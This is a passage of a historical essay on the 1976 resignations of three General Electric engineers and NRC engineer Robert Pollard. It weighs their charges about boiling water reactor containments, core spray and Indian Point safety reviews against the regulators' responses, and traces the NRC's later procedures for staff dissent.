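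The NRC's staff also met the three engineers. At the end of March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) wrote to a congressman that it had concluded the regulatory process was already adequately considering the engineers' concerns.

The Advisory Committee divided the charges among five working groups. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), a transcript of one public meeting, contains General Electric's answers to many of them. Gail Ross, who managed licensing for the company's operating plants, said the "exhaustive efforts" to discredit the industry had "not come up with a single new issue" and that the company did not materially disagree with the NRC staff's responses. The transcript gives one side's account of the dispute, since the participants listed at the start of the meeting included the company, plant owners and other manufacturers, but not the engineers.

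| Subject of the charge | General Electric's answer |
|---|---|
| Cracks in feedwater spargers, the pipes that distribute returning water inside the reactor vessel | Six of twenty plants inspected had cracks. Operators could not detect a crack while the plant ran, but a gross failure would show up as uneven power. A tighter fit reduced the vibration. |
| Vibration inside the core, which could wear through the channels around the fuel | Affected plants cut their power, then shut down to plug the flow holes that caused the vibration. |
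| Slower shutdown by the control rods late in a fuel cycle | The company had found that its calculations were not conservative and had corrected them. Some plants had to reduce power late in the cycle. |
| Loss of neutron-absorbing boron from control rods | The rods that failed at the Dresden 1 plant were special test rods. Production rods had shown no loss. |
| Cracks in the collet, a part of the control rod drive | No drive had failed to operate because of them, including drives tested to six times their expected lifetime. |

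In most of these answers General Electric accepted that the fault was real but disputed its consequences. The company also pointed out what look like mistakes by the engineers. They had linked the rod block monitor, a safety device, to an accident in which a control rod drops out of the core. The company replied that this accident mattered only at low power, whereas the monitor worked only above 30 per cent power and guarded against a different accident. The engineers had also blamed vibration for leaking seals on instruments in the core, but the company pointed out that the same seals had failed in older models that did not vibrate significantly.

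Herbert Isbin, who chaired the meeting, had already said that one subject, core spray, was new to the Advisory Committee, so Ross's claim that nothing was new was not quite right. In an emergency, water sprays down onto the fuel from two ring-shaped pipes above the core. The engineers charged that General Electric had tested the evenness of the spray only in cold conditions, and they referred to European tests in which rising steam might stop water from reaching the fuel.

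Pat Marriott, who managed General Electric's emergency cooling analysis, thought they meant tests that a Swedish manufacturer had run in 1974. The tests showed that the cone of water from a nozzle could change shape in steam under pressure. General Electric learned of this in May 1974 and tested its own nozzles. The spray from some narrowed significantly, the spray from others barely changed, and one type sprayed 7 to 10 degrees off centre.

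Marriott had a good answer to the charge that this endangered the core. A typical ring had 130 nozzles with overlapping sprays, so each fuel bundle received water from many of them. When the company rebuilt an older ring with much narrower sprays, the overall distribution of water changed little. In all but the earliest plants, water rising from the bottom of the vessel would cool the core even if the spray removed no heat. He rejected the claim that there had been no thermal tests, since the company had tested single nozzles in steam and had tested fuel assemblies at full power. But he confirmed that the full-scale test of how the water spread used air at room temperature, with fans to imitate rising steam. He also said that the company still planned to measure how neighbouring sprays interacted.

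General Electric had told the NRC's staff about the nozzles soon after the Swedish tests. The Advisory Committee took up the subject only after the engineers had testified. The engineers' charge was partly wrong and did not show that core spray would fail. But it led outside experts to discuss, in a public meeting, a problem that the company and the NRC's staff had been discussing privately.

### How water can damage the building that contains it

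The containment charge was stronger, and Bridenbaugh knew the subject firsthand. A conventional "dry" containment is large and strong enough to hold all the steam that a broken pipe releases. General Electric's pressure suppression design condenses the steam in a pool of water, so the containment can be smaller and weaker. In the Mark I, the oldest version, the reactor sits inside a steel vessel shaped like a light bulb, called the drywell. A doughnut-shaped chamber called the torus, partly filled with water, surrounds the drywell at a lower level. Large pipes carry steam from the drywell to a ring of smaller pipes, called downcomers, which end three to four feet below the surface of the pool. A typical plant has 48 to 120 downcomers, each about two feet across.

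The design has to withstand what happens in the first few seconds after a large pipe breaks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report* (1980) on the Mark I sets out the sequence:

1. Pressure in the drywell rises quickly and forces the water standing in the downcomers out into the pool. Jets of water hit whatever lies below.
2. The air that filled the drywell follows. It forms bubbles at the ends of the downcomers, almost at drywell pressure, which push down on the floor of the torus.
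3. The bubbles expand and throw a solid layer of water upwards. This is pool swell. The water strikes the pipes and other structures above the pool.
4. The rising water compresses the air trapped above it, which pushes the torus upwards. The water then breaks into froth and falls back.

Pool swell lasts about three to five seconds. Steam follows the air and makes the pressure in the pool oscillate as it condenses. When the flow of steam weakens, water repeatedly re-enters the downcomers, causing irregular pulses that engineers call chugging. If these forces tore the torus or broke the pipes that lead into it, steam could escape uncondensed into a building too weak to hold it.

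The other set of loads comes from relief valves, which open when pressure in a boiling water reactor rises too far, for instance after the turbine trips, and discharge steam into the same pool. The steam pushes the air in the discharge pipe into the water, where the air forms a bubble that expands and contracts several times and shakes the torus. If the valve stays open long enough to heat the water around the pipe, the steam condenses unevenly and the pressure swings become severe. Owners could expect relief valves to open during a plant's working life, even if it never had a major pipe break.

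General Electric had tested pressure suppression between 1958 and 1962, for plants at Humboldt Bay and Bodega Bay in California. Those tests, the main experimental basis for the Mark I, measured the pressure the containment would have to hold. Engineers did not recognise the force of the moving water until General Electric tested its newer Mark III design between 1972 and 1974, with better instruments and computers to process the results. Tests abroad revealed the pressure oscillations from condensing steam, and experience at operating plants showed the effects the relief valves could have.

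By then utilities had built or were building many Mark I plants. The NRC eventually counted 25 in the United States, including Pilgrim, where the Union of Concerned Scientists had begun its challenge to emergency cooling. None had a containment designed for these loads.

### Whether to keep the plants running

In February 1975 the NRC wrote to every utility with a Mark I plant about the relief valves, and in April it wrote again about the loads from a pipe break. It asked the owners to calculate the forces and their effect on the containment. The utilities formed an owners' group, with General Electric as its lead technical organisation, and planned a short programme to show that the plants could keep running and a longer one to restore their safety margins.

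The company and the regulator therefore knew about the problem a year before Bridenbaugh resigned. An intervenor with access to the official correspondence might have learned of it too, but would not have learned that an engineer who had led the industry's review of containments wanted some of the plants shut down.

Robert Sobon gave General Electric's answer at the Advisory Committee's meeting in March 1976. He did not deny that the loads were real, but argued, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, that nuclear plants have large margins of safety because designers assume unlikely accidents, use materials that are generally stronger than the handbooks state, and calculate conservatively. When new information casts doubt on an old design, he said, these margins give engineers time to study it without undue risk to the public. He added that owners made quick changes where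 they could. Mark I plants were already keeping the drywell at a higher pressure than the torus, which pushes some of the water out of the downcomers so that an accident would throw less of it about.

This is a reasonable way to treat a small correction to a well-understood load. It is harder to accept when the designers left a load out altogether, because nobody knows how much of the margin that load uses until someone calculates it. The case for keeping the plants open therefore depended on how quickly and how well the owners could do that calculation.

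The NRC published its conclusions on the short programme in December 1977, more than two and a half years after its letters. It judged the plants against the "most probable" loads rather than the worst plausible ones, and required that the structures bear twice the most probable loads before failing. The staff concluded that this was enough to protect the public. The NRC then exempted the operating plants from its ordinary rules on structural safety factors for about two years, until the longer programme was complete.

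Those exemptions are the best support for Bridenbaugh's technical charge, since plants with their intended margins would not have needed them. They don't show that he was right about shutting plants down. The NRC had considered the risk of letting the plants run and accepted it, and no accident in the meantime proved the agency wrong. But large pipe breaks are rare, so luck could explain the lack of an accident as well as good engineering could.

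The longer programme led to four kinds of modification. Owners could maintain the pressure difference between drywell and torus, reduce how far the downcomers reached into the pool, or fit deflectors to protect the pipework from rising water. They could also replace the open ends of the relief-valve pipes with perforated sections called quenchers, which greatly reduced the loads. Each owner would analyse its own plant and choose a combination that restored the original margin. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the general method in July 1980, the commission still lacked an acceptable figure for one of the loads on the downcomers.

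The NRC dealt with the same forces in the newer Mark II containments, starting with the Zimmer, Shoreham and LaSalle plants. It finished with the Mark III in August 1984 (Fields and Kudrick, *Mark III LOCA-Related Hydrodynamic Load Definition*, 1984), twelve years after the tests that first exposed the problem.

The engineers' resignations did not start these expensive changes to a large number of reactors. The NRC's letters, the owners' group and at least the first precaution, the pressure difference, came from a process that was under way before the Joint Committee's hearings. Public attention may have made it harder for the owners to drop or delay the work. In its own history of the problem, the NRC credits the Mark III tests, foreign tests and operating experience, and does not mention the three men.

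### The Hanauer and Hendrie memoranda

Some of the regulator's officials had doubted pressure suppression before any of this became public. Stephen Hanauer, who had chaired the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, worried about "bypass", in which steam reaches the air above the pool without passing through the water. In November 1971 he circulated a draft review that dealt with this hazard in General Electric's containments (Hanauer, 1971).

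Ten months later he went much further. Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, recommended that the AEC discourage the design and, after a date perhaps two years off, stop accepting it in applications for construction permits. He sent the memorandum to senior colleagues on 20 September 1972 as "an idea to kick around", but he had specific reasons:

- **Valves.** The Mark I and II relied on valves between the two parts of the containment, and one that stuck open would let steam bypass the pool. At Quad Cities 2 in Illinois, five had recently stuck partly open, and the indicators that should have revealed this had not worked properly.
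- **Hydrogen.** An accident would produce the same amount of hydrogen in a small containment as in a large one, so it would make up a larger share of the atmosphere. The smaller General Electric designs needed an atmosphere without oxygen to prevent an explosion.
- **Testing.** Approved test programmes did not check either the strength of the barrier between the two parts or how much it leaked.
- **Old data.** The AEC had gone back to General Electric's ten-year-old tests and decided that the company had interpreted them wrongly, using data that did not apply to accident conditions. The AEC had accepted that interpretation for years.

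Hanauer also doubted that the design saved much money once all the costs were included. He did think the pools were probably big enough for the rate at which steam would arrive. He did not mention pool swell, which General Electric was only beginning to investigate.

Joseph Hendrie, another senior regulator, replied in a two-paragraph note on 25 September (Hendrie 1972). He found a ban "attractive" in some ways and granted that dry containments had "brute simplicity" and no bypass problem. But he wrote that everyone in the field, including the AEC's own staff and the Advisory Committee, had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". It would call the operation of licensed plants into question, might make other plants impossible to license, and would create more turmoil than he could stand thinking about.

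Hendrie did not dispute any of Hanauer's technical points. His reply was a short note to a colleague, and he may have had engineering reasons that he didn't write down, but the reasons he gave were about the effect on the industry and the agency. An outsider reading the public file would have seen only that the AEC approved these containments, not that one senior official wanted to phase them out or that another thought the idea too disruptive to pursue.

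It is not clear when the public first saw the exchange. In a 2011 blog post, the Union of Concerned Scientists said it had obtained the documents through a Freedom of Information Act request and released them in October 1972. That would have been remarkably fast, within about a month of Hendrie's reply. The political reaction came in 1978, when Hendrie was chairman of the NRC and Senator Robert Stafford asked for a hearing on the two memoranda.

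Hendrie, still a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explained in an August 1980 letter to Senator Gary Hart that the subcommittee had cancelled the hearing because "an unhappy encounter" had left him with a broken jaw. Scheduling difficulties and the Three Mile Island accident then delayed it further, and Stafford questioned both men in February 1980. In the letter, Hendrie also responded to the Union of Concerned Scientists' criticisms of other internal papers he had released in 1978. He said that his notes from 1972 to 1974 were often cryptic and sometimes contained attempts at wry humour or showed bad temper, and that readers who did not know the background could easily misread them.

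This is a fair warning about leaked or released documents in general, but it does less to explain the reply to Hanauer, which is fairly clear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments* responded to Hanauer's concerns because members of Congress and the public were discussing them. But regulators did not phase out the design, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 35 American boiling water reactors still using it in 2011.

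### From defectors to consultants

After the California campaign, the three engineers set up a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates, named after their initials. It worked on nuclear power for state governments, federal agencies and foreign governments, and advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Bridenbaugh also joined people from utilities, Oak Ridge and the engineering company Bechtel in a workshop for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on standardising nuclear plants.

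Gross had found that opponents of nuclear plants lacked specialists who no longer depended on the industry for a living, and the firm offered them. A state or a citizens' group could hire these specialists to read technical documents as well as to testify about their own past work.

In 1976 Bridenbaugh could report on an engineering review that was still going on. A few years later he and his partners were offering expert opinion, based on experience that grew older each year and on documents that other people had to obtain for them. Such opinion can still be valuable, but a board would have good reason to judge it like any other paid expert's analysis rather than as inside information.

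### Fukushima and the Mark I

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 brought the engineers back into the news, because five of the six reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had Mark I containments. The plant lost power, the fuel overheated and pressure built up. TIME's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* claimed that this crisis was "precisely the issue" that had driven Bridenbaugh to resign. NBC Bay Area reported that the three had left because they feared the reactor might be unstable in an earthquake.

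Neither description fits the charge about containment loads. The charge concerned the violent movement of water in the seconds after a pipe broke, and the shaking caused by relief valves. At Fukushima, the tsunami cut off the power needed for cooling, and the reactors overheated over hours and days. Bridenbaugh told interviewers that, as far as he knew, the plant's owner had corrected the flaws he identified, at considerable expense. ABC News (2011) reported that he compared the work to strengthening California's highway bridges against earthquakes.

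Hanauer's memorandum is somewhat closer to what happened at Fukushima. He had warned that a small containment makes hydrogen more dangerous, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel did explode. But the gas had first escaped from the containments, and the explosions wrecked the buildings around them. The oxygen-free atmosphere that Hanauer described was a precaution against an explosion inside the containment.

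The accident is more relevant to a general weakness of small containments, which have less room for steam and gas when cooling fails for a long time. Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, had said years earlier that he did not have the "same warm feeling" about General Electric's containments as about larger dry ones, and had urged plant owners to think seriously about how theirs would cope with a severe accident. In 2011, Bridenbaugh accepted that the retrofits had dealt with his original complaint but still considered the Mark I a little more likely than other designs to lose its containment in an accident.

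## Robert Pollard and dissent inside the NRC

Robert Pollard testified alongside the three General Electric engineers at the Joint Committee's hearings in early 1976. Unlike the engineers, who knew how their company designed and tested reactors, Pollard had worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and knew how it decided that a reactor was safe enough to license. He claimed that the published reasons for those decisions left out problems the staff knew about.

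Pollard resigned on 13 January 1976. The NRC's chairman, William Anders, learned of it from Mike Wallace of CBS during a filmed interview, a few minutes after Pollard had given his supervisor the letter. In a press release a week later, the NRC (1976) said that Wallace had described Pollard's general complaints about management and some specific points about the Indian Point plant in New York. Pollard had evidently briefed CBS before he told his employer, so his departure, like those of the General Electric engineers, was timed for publicity.

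The NRC announced two inquiries in the press release. Benard Rusche, who directed reactor regulation, would examine how the staff had dealt with the safety issues. Thomas McTiernan, the agency's inspector, would look into how employees' concerns reached senior managers. Pollard had worked in Rusche's office, so Rusche was reviewing his own staff's decisions. The NRC also said that other technical staff had already examined and resolved every safety issue Pollard had raised so far. It said this while it was still trying to get details from him, and more than two weeks before he finished his written report.

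Pollard called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen", according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. Charles Luce, chairman of Consolidated Edison, which had built the plants, answered that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. That was weak evidence about the two reactors Pollard was criticising. Unit 2 had not yet reached its first refuelling, and Pollard had still been coordinating the licensing review of Unit 3. Most of the twelve years must have come from the older Unit 1, which the NRC was refusing to let run until the company finished safety improvements.

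### What a project manager could see

Pollard described his career in the *Affidavit of Robert D. Pollard* (1980). He learned about reactors in the Navy, where he trained other operators and supervised reactor control on the submarine USS *Sargo*. After earning a degree in electrical engineering, he joined the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1969. He reviewed reactor protection systems, controls and emergency power supplies for five years. In September 1974 he became a project manager and coordinated the whole safety review for Indian Point 3, Comanche Peak in Texas and Catawba in South Carolina.

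A project manager saw the review before the agency edited it. Specialists in each branch sent the utility rounds of questions, and by the second round they could take a "position" on what the utility should change. They then wrote "inputs" for the Safety Evaluation Report, where the staff explained to the public and the licensing board why it found a plant acceptable. Some reports to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards were labeled "Official Use Only". A project manager could read all of this and ask a specialist in person why an objection had disappeared.

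An intervenor had the application, some of the correspondence and the finished report. If the report didn't mention a weakness, there was a good chance nobody would raise it at the hearing.

### Valves that did not meet the rule

Many pipes pass through the wall of a reactor's containment. After an accident, valves must close them to keep radioactive material from escaping. In *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, Pollard (1976) compared the valves at Indian Point 3 with the NRC's General Design Criteria, the minimum requirements for a plant's basic design.

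Criteria 55 and 56 allowed four arrangements, each using valves that were locked shut, valves that closed automatically, or both. A utility could use another arrangement only if it showed that the provisions for a specific class of lines were acceptable "on some other defined basis". Pollard said that many lines at Indian Point 3 matched none of the four arrangements, and that neither the utility nor the staff had identified an exempt class of lines or defined another basis. The utility proposed to run the plant with some valves open that did not close automatically, and to rely on an operator to close them in an accident.

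The staff's Safety Evaluation Report, issued in September 1973, concluded that the design met the "intent" of the criteria. Pollard, who became project manager a year later, asked the containment specialists why. He reported that they knew the design did not meet the criteria, but considered it no different from other licensed plants and thought it was too late to require changes.

If he reported them accurately, the staff had recognised a departure from the rule, and "intent" covered it. The comparison with other plants is not very reassuring either, since those plants may have had the same fault. Pollard thought the valves at Indian Point 2 were probably as bad or worse. But his immediate request was a modest one, that the NRC re-evaluate the valves and, if it still found them acceptable, publish its technical reasons.

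He objected at least as much to how the staff had written the report. It described the valves that closed automatically and explained that two barriers protected against any single failure. It omitted the valves that operators had to close, and how the staff had judged whether operators could be relied on to close them. A board or an intervenor reading the report would have had no reason to ask about either.

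The NRC formed a task group to re-examine every technical subject in Pollard's report. At the end of March it sent the group's report to Benjamin Gilman, a New York congressman, and told him that the group had found "adequate consideration" of each subject. It added that none of the subjects was new. Pollard's complaint about the valve problem was that the specialists knew about it and had accepted it without stating a reason. He had never claimed to have discovered it, and a finding that the specialists had considered it does not contradict him.

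Reviewers who later went over Pollard's allegations with Consolidated Edison, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, agreed with the NRC on almost everything. The two exceptions were the chance that a tornado would damage Unit 2 buildings that held safety equipment, and the isolation of two auxiliary steam lines at both units. Pollard had described "many" lines rather than two, but his charge about the valves was at least partly right.

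### Cables that could fail together

Pollard had more personal authority on the plants' electrical systems. Safety reviews relied on the single failure criterion, which requires a plant to cope with an accident even if any one safety component fails. Designers meet it by installing duplicate equipment. The duplicates and their cables need to be kept apart so that a single event can't disable both sets. The 1975 cable-room fire at Browns Ferry had recently shown that one fire could do so when they were too close together.

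Pollard concluded that duplicate systems at Indian Point 2 and 3 were inadequately separated, and that little except luck prevented a failure that would disable them together. At Unit 2, the safety cables ran through a single tunnel, and the emergency diesel generators stood together in a sheet-metal building. The utility had built a concrete wall to protect the diesels' shared control panel but nothing to protect the diesels from one another. Pollard found this inconsistent with the utility's claim that no diesel explosion had ever damaged its surroundings.

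Unit 3 had two cable tunnels, but Pollard did not think this helped much. After an accident, the plant needed two of its three sets of safety equipment to work. If three sets of cables share two tunnels, one tunnel must carry at least two sets, and a fire there could leave only one set working.

Pollard's knowledge of the files mattered most here, because they showed that other staff had reached much the same conclusion as early as 1969. According to an internal account he quoted, a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee was "appalled" when the staff described Unit 2's electrical weaknesses at a meeting in April 1970. Later papers described the same items as "accepted", "resolved" or "approved with some reluctance", though some remained unresolved. Pollard inferred from the two reports marked "Official Use Only" that the staff had accepted some items because so much else at the plant was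 deficient that fixing a few would have done little good. In other cases, he thought the staff had decided that better protection would take too much time and money.

The Joint Committee asked the Advisory Committee to check the 1970 episode. The Advisory Committee's chairman, Moeller (1976), replied in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that the minutes did not show the subcommittee or the full committee using the word "appalled". He confirmed that the members had been dissatisfied with the design and layout of the electrical and control systems, and said the utility had then made several changes that the members found acceptable.

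This leaves the word itself in doubt. The quotation evidently came from the staff's notes, which might record a blunt remark that the official minutes left out. But the substance of Pollard's account still holds, as does the utility's best answer to it, that the committee was satisfied in the end. An intervenor could have read the committee's final letter, but would have learned only of that outcome.

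### Whether to run a plant with an open question

Another of Pollard's examples raises the question of who should bear the burden of proof. After an accident, much of the water from the reactor and the emergency cooling system collects at the bottom of the containment. Engineers had recently discovered that this water could submerge and disable many valves there, including some meant to deal with the accident.

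Consolidated Edison proposed to raise a few of the valve motors at Unit 3 above the expected water level and do without the rest. This plan would require new procedures and some modified equipment, because operators would have to take certain steps by hand soon after the accident began. Pollard asked whether the platforms for the raised motors could withstand an earthquake, whether operators might need the submerged valves if the accident took an unexpected course, and what else would be under water. He objected that nobody had analysed these questions properly, but did not claim that the answers were bad.

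Unit 2 was more urgent because it was already running. The latest letter Pollard knew of suggested that the unit's owner would change nothing before a refuelling shutdown planned for April. He called this "totally irresponsible". He argued that a regulator should let a plant operate only when there are sound technical grounds for thinking it safe. He thought the NRC instead let plants run until somebody produced sound technical grounds for closing them.

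The Advisory Committee took a different view, which it explained when the Joint Committee asked how many unresolved safety issues a plant should be allowed to have. Moeller sorted such issues into five categories of increasing seriousness. A plant could safely have many issues in the first three, which included marginal engineering practice and conditions that further study would probably show to be harmless. The fourth covered unlikely accidents with serious consequences, where a remedy might require long study or large modifications. The committee would tolerate only a few of these, because the risks add up, and only for a limited time. The fifth covered likely events with possibly serious consequences. The owner should normally correct these issues before the plant ran, although reduced power or other restrictions might be enough in the meantime.

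The submerged valves probably belonged in the fourth category. The NRC reasoned the same way when it let Mark I plants operate while their owners studied the forces on the containment. This approach is defensible, since an agency that closed a plant over every open question would probably have few plants running. But it depends on someone keeping count of the open questions, and Moeller admitted that the committee relied mainly on engineering judgement because nobody had a fully quantitative method. The committee suggested an interim goal that each reactor built over the next several years have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident with serious consequences for the public.

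### How far the inquiries bore him out

Moeller's answers are the most useful check on Pollard's charge that the staff presented safety problems too favourably. The Advisory Committee depended on the staff for information but did not work for them, and it was broadly friendly towards them. The committee told Congress that the public could have confidence in the staff's dedication and the quality of their reviews.

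The Joint Committee asked whether the staff had ever toned down a safety issue in its reports. Moeller said that the staff had generally presented matters clearly and on time, with a few exceptions. He added that some staff members liked to have a new problem nearly solved before they announced it, which might affect when they reported it. Such a delay is less serious than concealment, but outsiders would still have heard about a problem only when the staff was ready to say it had been dealt with.

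The committee also listed six issues raised by Pollard and the General Electric engineers that were new to it. The staff had considered four of them, including the effect of a sudden temperature change on the concrete pedestal that supports a reactor, and decided they were not a problem. It therefore had not told the committee about them or mentioned them in its Safety Evaluation Reports. The staff may have been right about all four, but neither the committee nor the public could check its judgement without knowing about it.

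The sixth issue was core spray. The committee searched its records and found that it had never received the minutes of a September 1974 discussion between the staff and General Electric. This could easily have been a clerical failure, and the staff's later review found no significant safety concern. But it shows that the NRC's official safety advisers could fail to receive a document, much as an intervenor could.

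Together, the replies support Pollard's account of what the staff knew and left out of its reports better than they support his conclusion that Indian Point was dangerous. His critics mostly responded to his claim that the plant was dangerous.

Ronald Fluegge, a 28-year-old NRC engineer, resigned later in 1976 and made a similar accusation. He told the *New York Times*, in an interview quoted in Fifth Estate's *Nuclear Plants* (1976), that the agency's safety evaluations were "carefully censored to conceal major safety problems". He also said that the NRC was withholding staff analyses from the public and letting dozens of large plants run despite known deficiencies. Nine other staff engineers said that the NRC had refused to act on serious safety questions.

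*Fifth Estate* complained that the NRC's 300-page study of the charges and a Senate committee's investigation had achieved nothing of consequence. It was a radical newspaper that opposed nuclear power, so its opinion of the outcome deserves some caution. The number of engineers matters more, because Pollard's complaint could no longer be attributed to one man's disappointment with how his colleagues had settled a few issues. But Fluegge already knew what Pollard had said, so he was not an entirely independent witness.

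### Pollard at the Union of Concerned Scientists

Pollard joined the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in February 1976 as a nuclear safety engineer. The group had taught itself reactor engineering to fight the AEC over emergency cooling, and it now employed someone who had run licensing reviews.

A former insider can give outsiders the name of a document. In April 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) filed a Freedom of Information Act request for papers from a file that Stephen Hanauer kept. The request, now in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records, identified the file by its nickname, the "Nugget File", and asked for everything in it dated after 22 October 1976. The UCS attached a list of papers to help with the search. Pollard may have told the group about the file, since he had worked in the same agency as Hanauer, but that is a guess.

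In February 1980 Pollard returned to the commissioners to report discrepancies in the Safety Evaluation Reports for Indian Point. A letter the following month invited the UCS to identify others so that the staff could review them. Ellyn Weiss, a lawyer for the UCS at Sheldon, Harmon & Weiss (1980), replied that the group might not be able to compile a complete list because the public could not see the staff's inputs to the reports. She suggested that the NRC staff do the comparison, since the NRC had those papers.

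She proposed three checks. The staff should compare its specialists' inputs with the published report and explain every change. It should compare the positions it took in its second round of questions with the final report and explain any it had dropped. It should also compare its 1976 testimony against Pollard with what it now required at Indian Point, starting with fire protection. This last check would show that Pollard had been right if the NRC had since imposed requirements that it had told Congress were unnecessary.

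The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff gave a much narrower reply to questions about Pollard's allegations. It said that it had already addressed the containment isolation valves, and that Pollard's own input and the final report were substantially the same. This responds well to the suspicion that managers had rewritten Pollard's work, but it does not settle whether they had softened other people's. Pollard was an electrical engineer, and by his own account the containment specialists had told him that the valves did not meet the criteria.

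### From witness to expert

By July 1980, when Pollard swore his affidavit, he was relying mainly on public material. The affidavit attacked the NRC's 16 June policy statement on what new plants would need before they could operate. The agency had drawn up these requirements after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor lost cooling water and its fuel was badly damaged.

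Pollard's subject was hydrogen from the fuel cladding. The emergency cooling rules limited the calculated reaction with steam to 1 per cent of the cladding. Other rules required equipment to control the hydrogen from five times the calculated amount, up to a maximum of 5 per cent. At Three Mile Island, between 30 and 50 per cent of the cladding reacted. The hydrogen exploded and raised the pressure in the containment to about 30 pounds per square inch. The containment survived because it was designed for more than that, but some others were designed for only 12 to 15 pounds per square inch. The same amount of hydrogen would also produce a higher pressure in a smaller building.

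He suggested that owners could use a different metal for the cladding, or stop operators from cutting off the cooling water before instruments showed that it was safe. The NRC could require hydrogen controls that could cope with a reaction involving all of the cladding, or have owners fill containments with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not explode. In its own plan, the NRC acknowledged that it did not know enough about hydrogen from badly damaged fuel and scheduled research until September 1982, and new plants could start up in the meantime.

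Under the policy statement, a utility seeking a licence could argue to a licensing board that an item on the NRC's list of new requirements was unnecessary, but intervenors could not argue that the list was too short. Pollard objected that this restriction on intervenors would prevent the public from challenging the hydrogen rules in a hearing, even though an accident had just exceeded the rules' limits several times over.

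The objection in Pollard's affidavit is strong, but it relies on almost no inside information from his time at the NRC. Other engineers had access to the same accident figures, regulations and policy statement. Pollard's experience helped him see how they fitted together, but a board would have had to judge the affidavit as expert opinion. His 1976 report, by contrast, described conversations and internal papers that an outside expert could not have known about.

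### A formal procedure for disagreement

Anders had asked the inspector in January 1976 to examine how staff made their views known. That same year the NRC told employees about an "open door" policy that let any of them ask to see any manager, including the chairman. The timing suggests that Pollard's resignation contributed to the policy, though pressure from Congress may have mattered as much.

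The NRC added a formal procedure for differing professional opinions in 1980. In an earlier draft issued for comment, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, it had promised to judge each opinion on its merits and pursue it to a resolution. Employees could use the procedure to dispute a prevailing staff view, a management decision or an established practice.

In 1988 the NRC added a less formal first step to its dissent process, called the "differing professional view". It required less paperwork and went to the director of the employee's office, where it was supposed to be reviewed by a panel that included someone the employee had endorsed. A differing professional opinion went higher, to the agency's executive director or the commissioners.

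The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1992) found that the agency often departed from these steps. The agency had sent cases to the wrong level, set up panels without the employee's representative, missed deadlines and, in at least one case, sent the result to the employee's supervisor instead of the employee. The review panel, made up of two managers, the personnel director and a union representative, recommended that, where possible, an opinion's reviewers should not have helped form the position it challenged. Pollard's charges in 1976 had gone to the head of the office he was criticising.

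The panel could not tell whether so few employees used the procedure because they settled most disagreements informally or because they were afraid. In a 1987 survey, about half the staff thought that filing a differing professional opinion could harm their careers. The climate seemed to have improved by the time of the new survey, but more than half of respondents either doubted that the policy was an effective way to express their views or did not know. The panel had also heard that the agency's culture discouraged people from exposing errors in past decisions. It admitted that it had little evidence to show whether such perceptions were accurate.

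The panel also looked for employees whose dissent had contributed significantly to public safety without proper recognition. Of the seven cases it considered, four were unfinished, and it did not think the other three warranted special recognition. Seven cases are too few to show that the procedure was useless, but they include no example of an opinion that changed an important decision.

The NRC has changed the procedure a good deal since then. After an inspector general's audit in 2000 and another panel's review in 2002, it rewrote its directive so extensively that it did not mark the individual changes. By 2008 employees could also refuse to agree to part of a draft document. The NRC's *Open Work Environment* explained that they could write down their objections early and attach them to the draft that went to managers for approval. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission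 Stories #194*, ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed one draft inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, so even a routine document could give several people a chance to object.

This comes closer to what Pollard wanted, because the disagreement stays with the decision it concerns. An objection helps an intervenor only if it is still there when the document becomes public. The Advisory Committee had long had a simpler arrangement. It deliberated in private, and Moeller argued that members needed this privacy to try out ideas and play devil's advocate. But any member who disagreed with the majority could add comments to the published report, so intervenors could see what the dispute was about without anyone having to resign.

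In August 2015 the NRC approved a directive on technical, legal and policy disagreements, which says that the agency wants employees and contractors to raise them without fear of reprisal (NRC, 2015). The procedure was still a subject of concern in June 2025, when former commissioners, senior leaders and staff met at a workshop on the agency's culture. One of the four sessions dealt with improving the process by which staff agree to documents, dealings with the agency's lawyers, and the handling of differing professional opinions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) says that the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they hear but not to reveal who said it.

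## The Reed Report, 1975 to 1987

In February 1976, about two weeks after resigning from General Electric, Richard Hubbard testified at the Joint Committee's hearings and urged the company to share an internal study of its boiling water reactors with the NRC. Few people outside the company had heard of the study, which became known as the Reed Report. After the hearings, outsiders could request it by name, and opponents of nuclear power kept doing so until General Electric released it in July 1987.

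### A study of why reactors stood idle

General Electric's chairman, Reginald Jones, ordered the study in autumn 1974 and put Charles Reed, a senior vice president, in charge. Reed told the Joint Committee that the company's turbine generators were available to run about 98.5 per cent of the time. He recalled a figure of about 72 per cent for the larger nuclear plants on one utility's system, and said that raising it to 85 per cent would be extremely valuable to any utility.

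His task force included nine of the company's most experienced scientists and engineers, seven of them from outside the nuclear division. It met eleven times, for two or three days each time, while ten smaller groups studied subjects such as fuel, materials and quality control. Its main report, dated July 1975, was about 140 pages long, with a 21-page summary. The smaller groups wrote another 713 pages of reports, which the task force used but did not endorse. General Electric (1978) gave these details in a legal memorandum, partly to correct a lawyer who had told a licensing board that the report was 1,000 pages long.

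According to the NRC staff's 1987 evaluation, Reed's group considered the design of the BWR-6, the company's newest model, incomplete and poorly integrated, because it had evolved in reaction to competitors' offers and regulators' demands. The group feared that some plants would have to run at as little as 80 per cent of their intended power for part of each fuel cycle. One of the ten supporting reports blamed a marketing strategy that had committed the company to larger and more powerful reactors before tests and operating experience had verified the designs.

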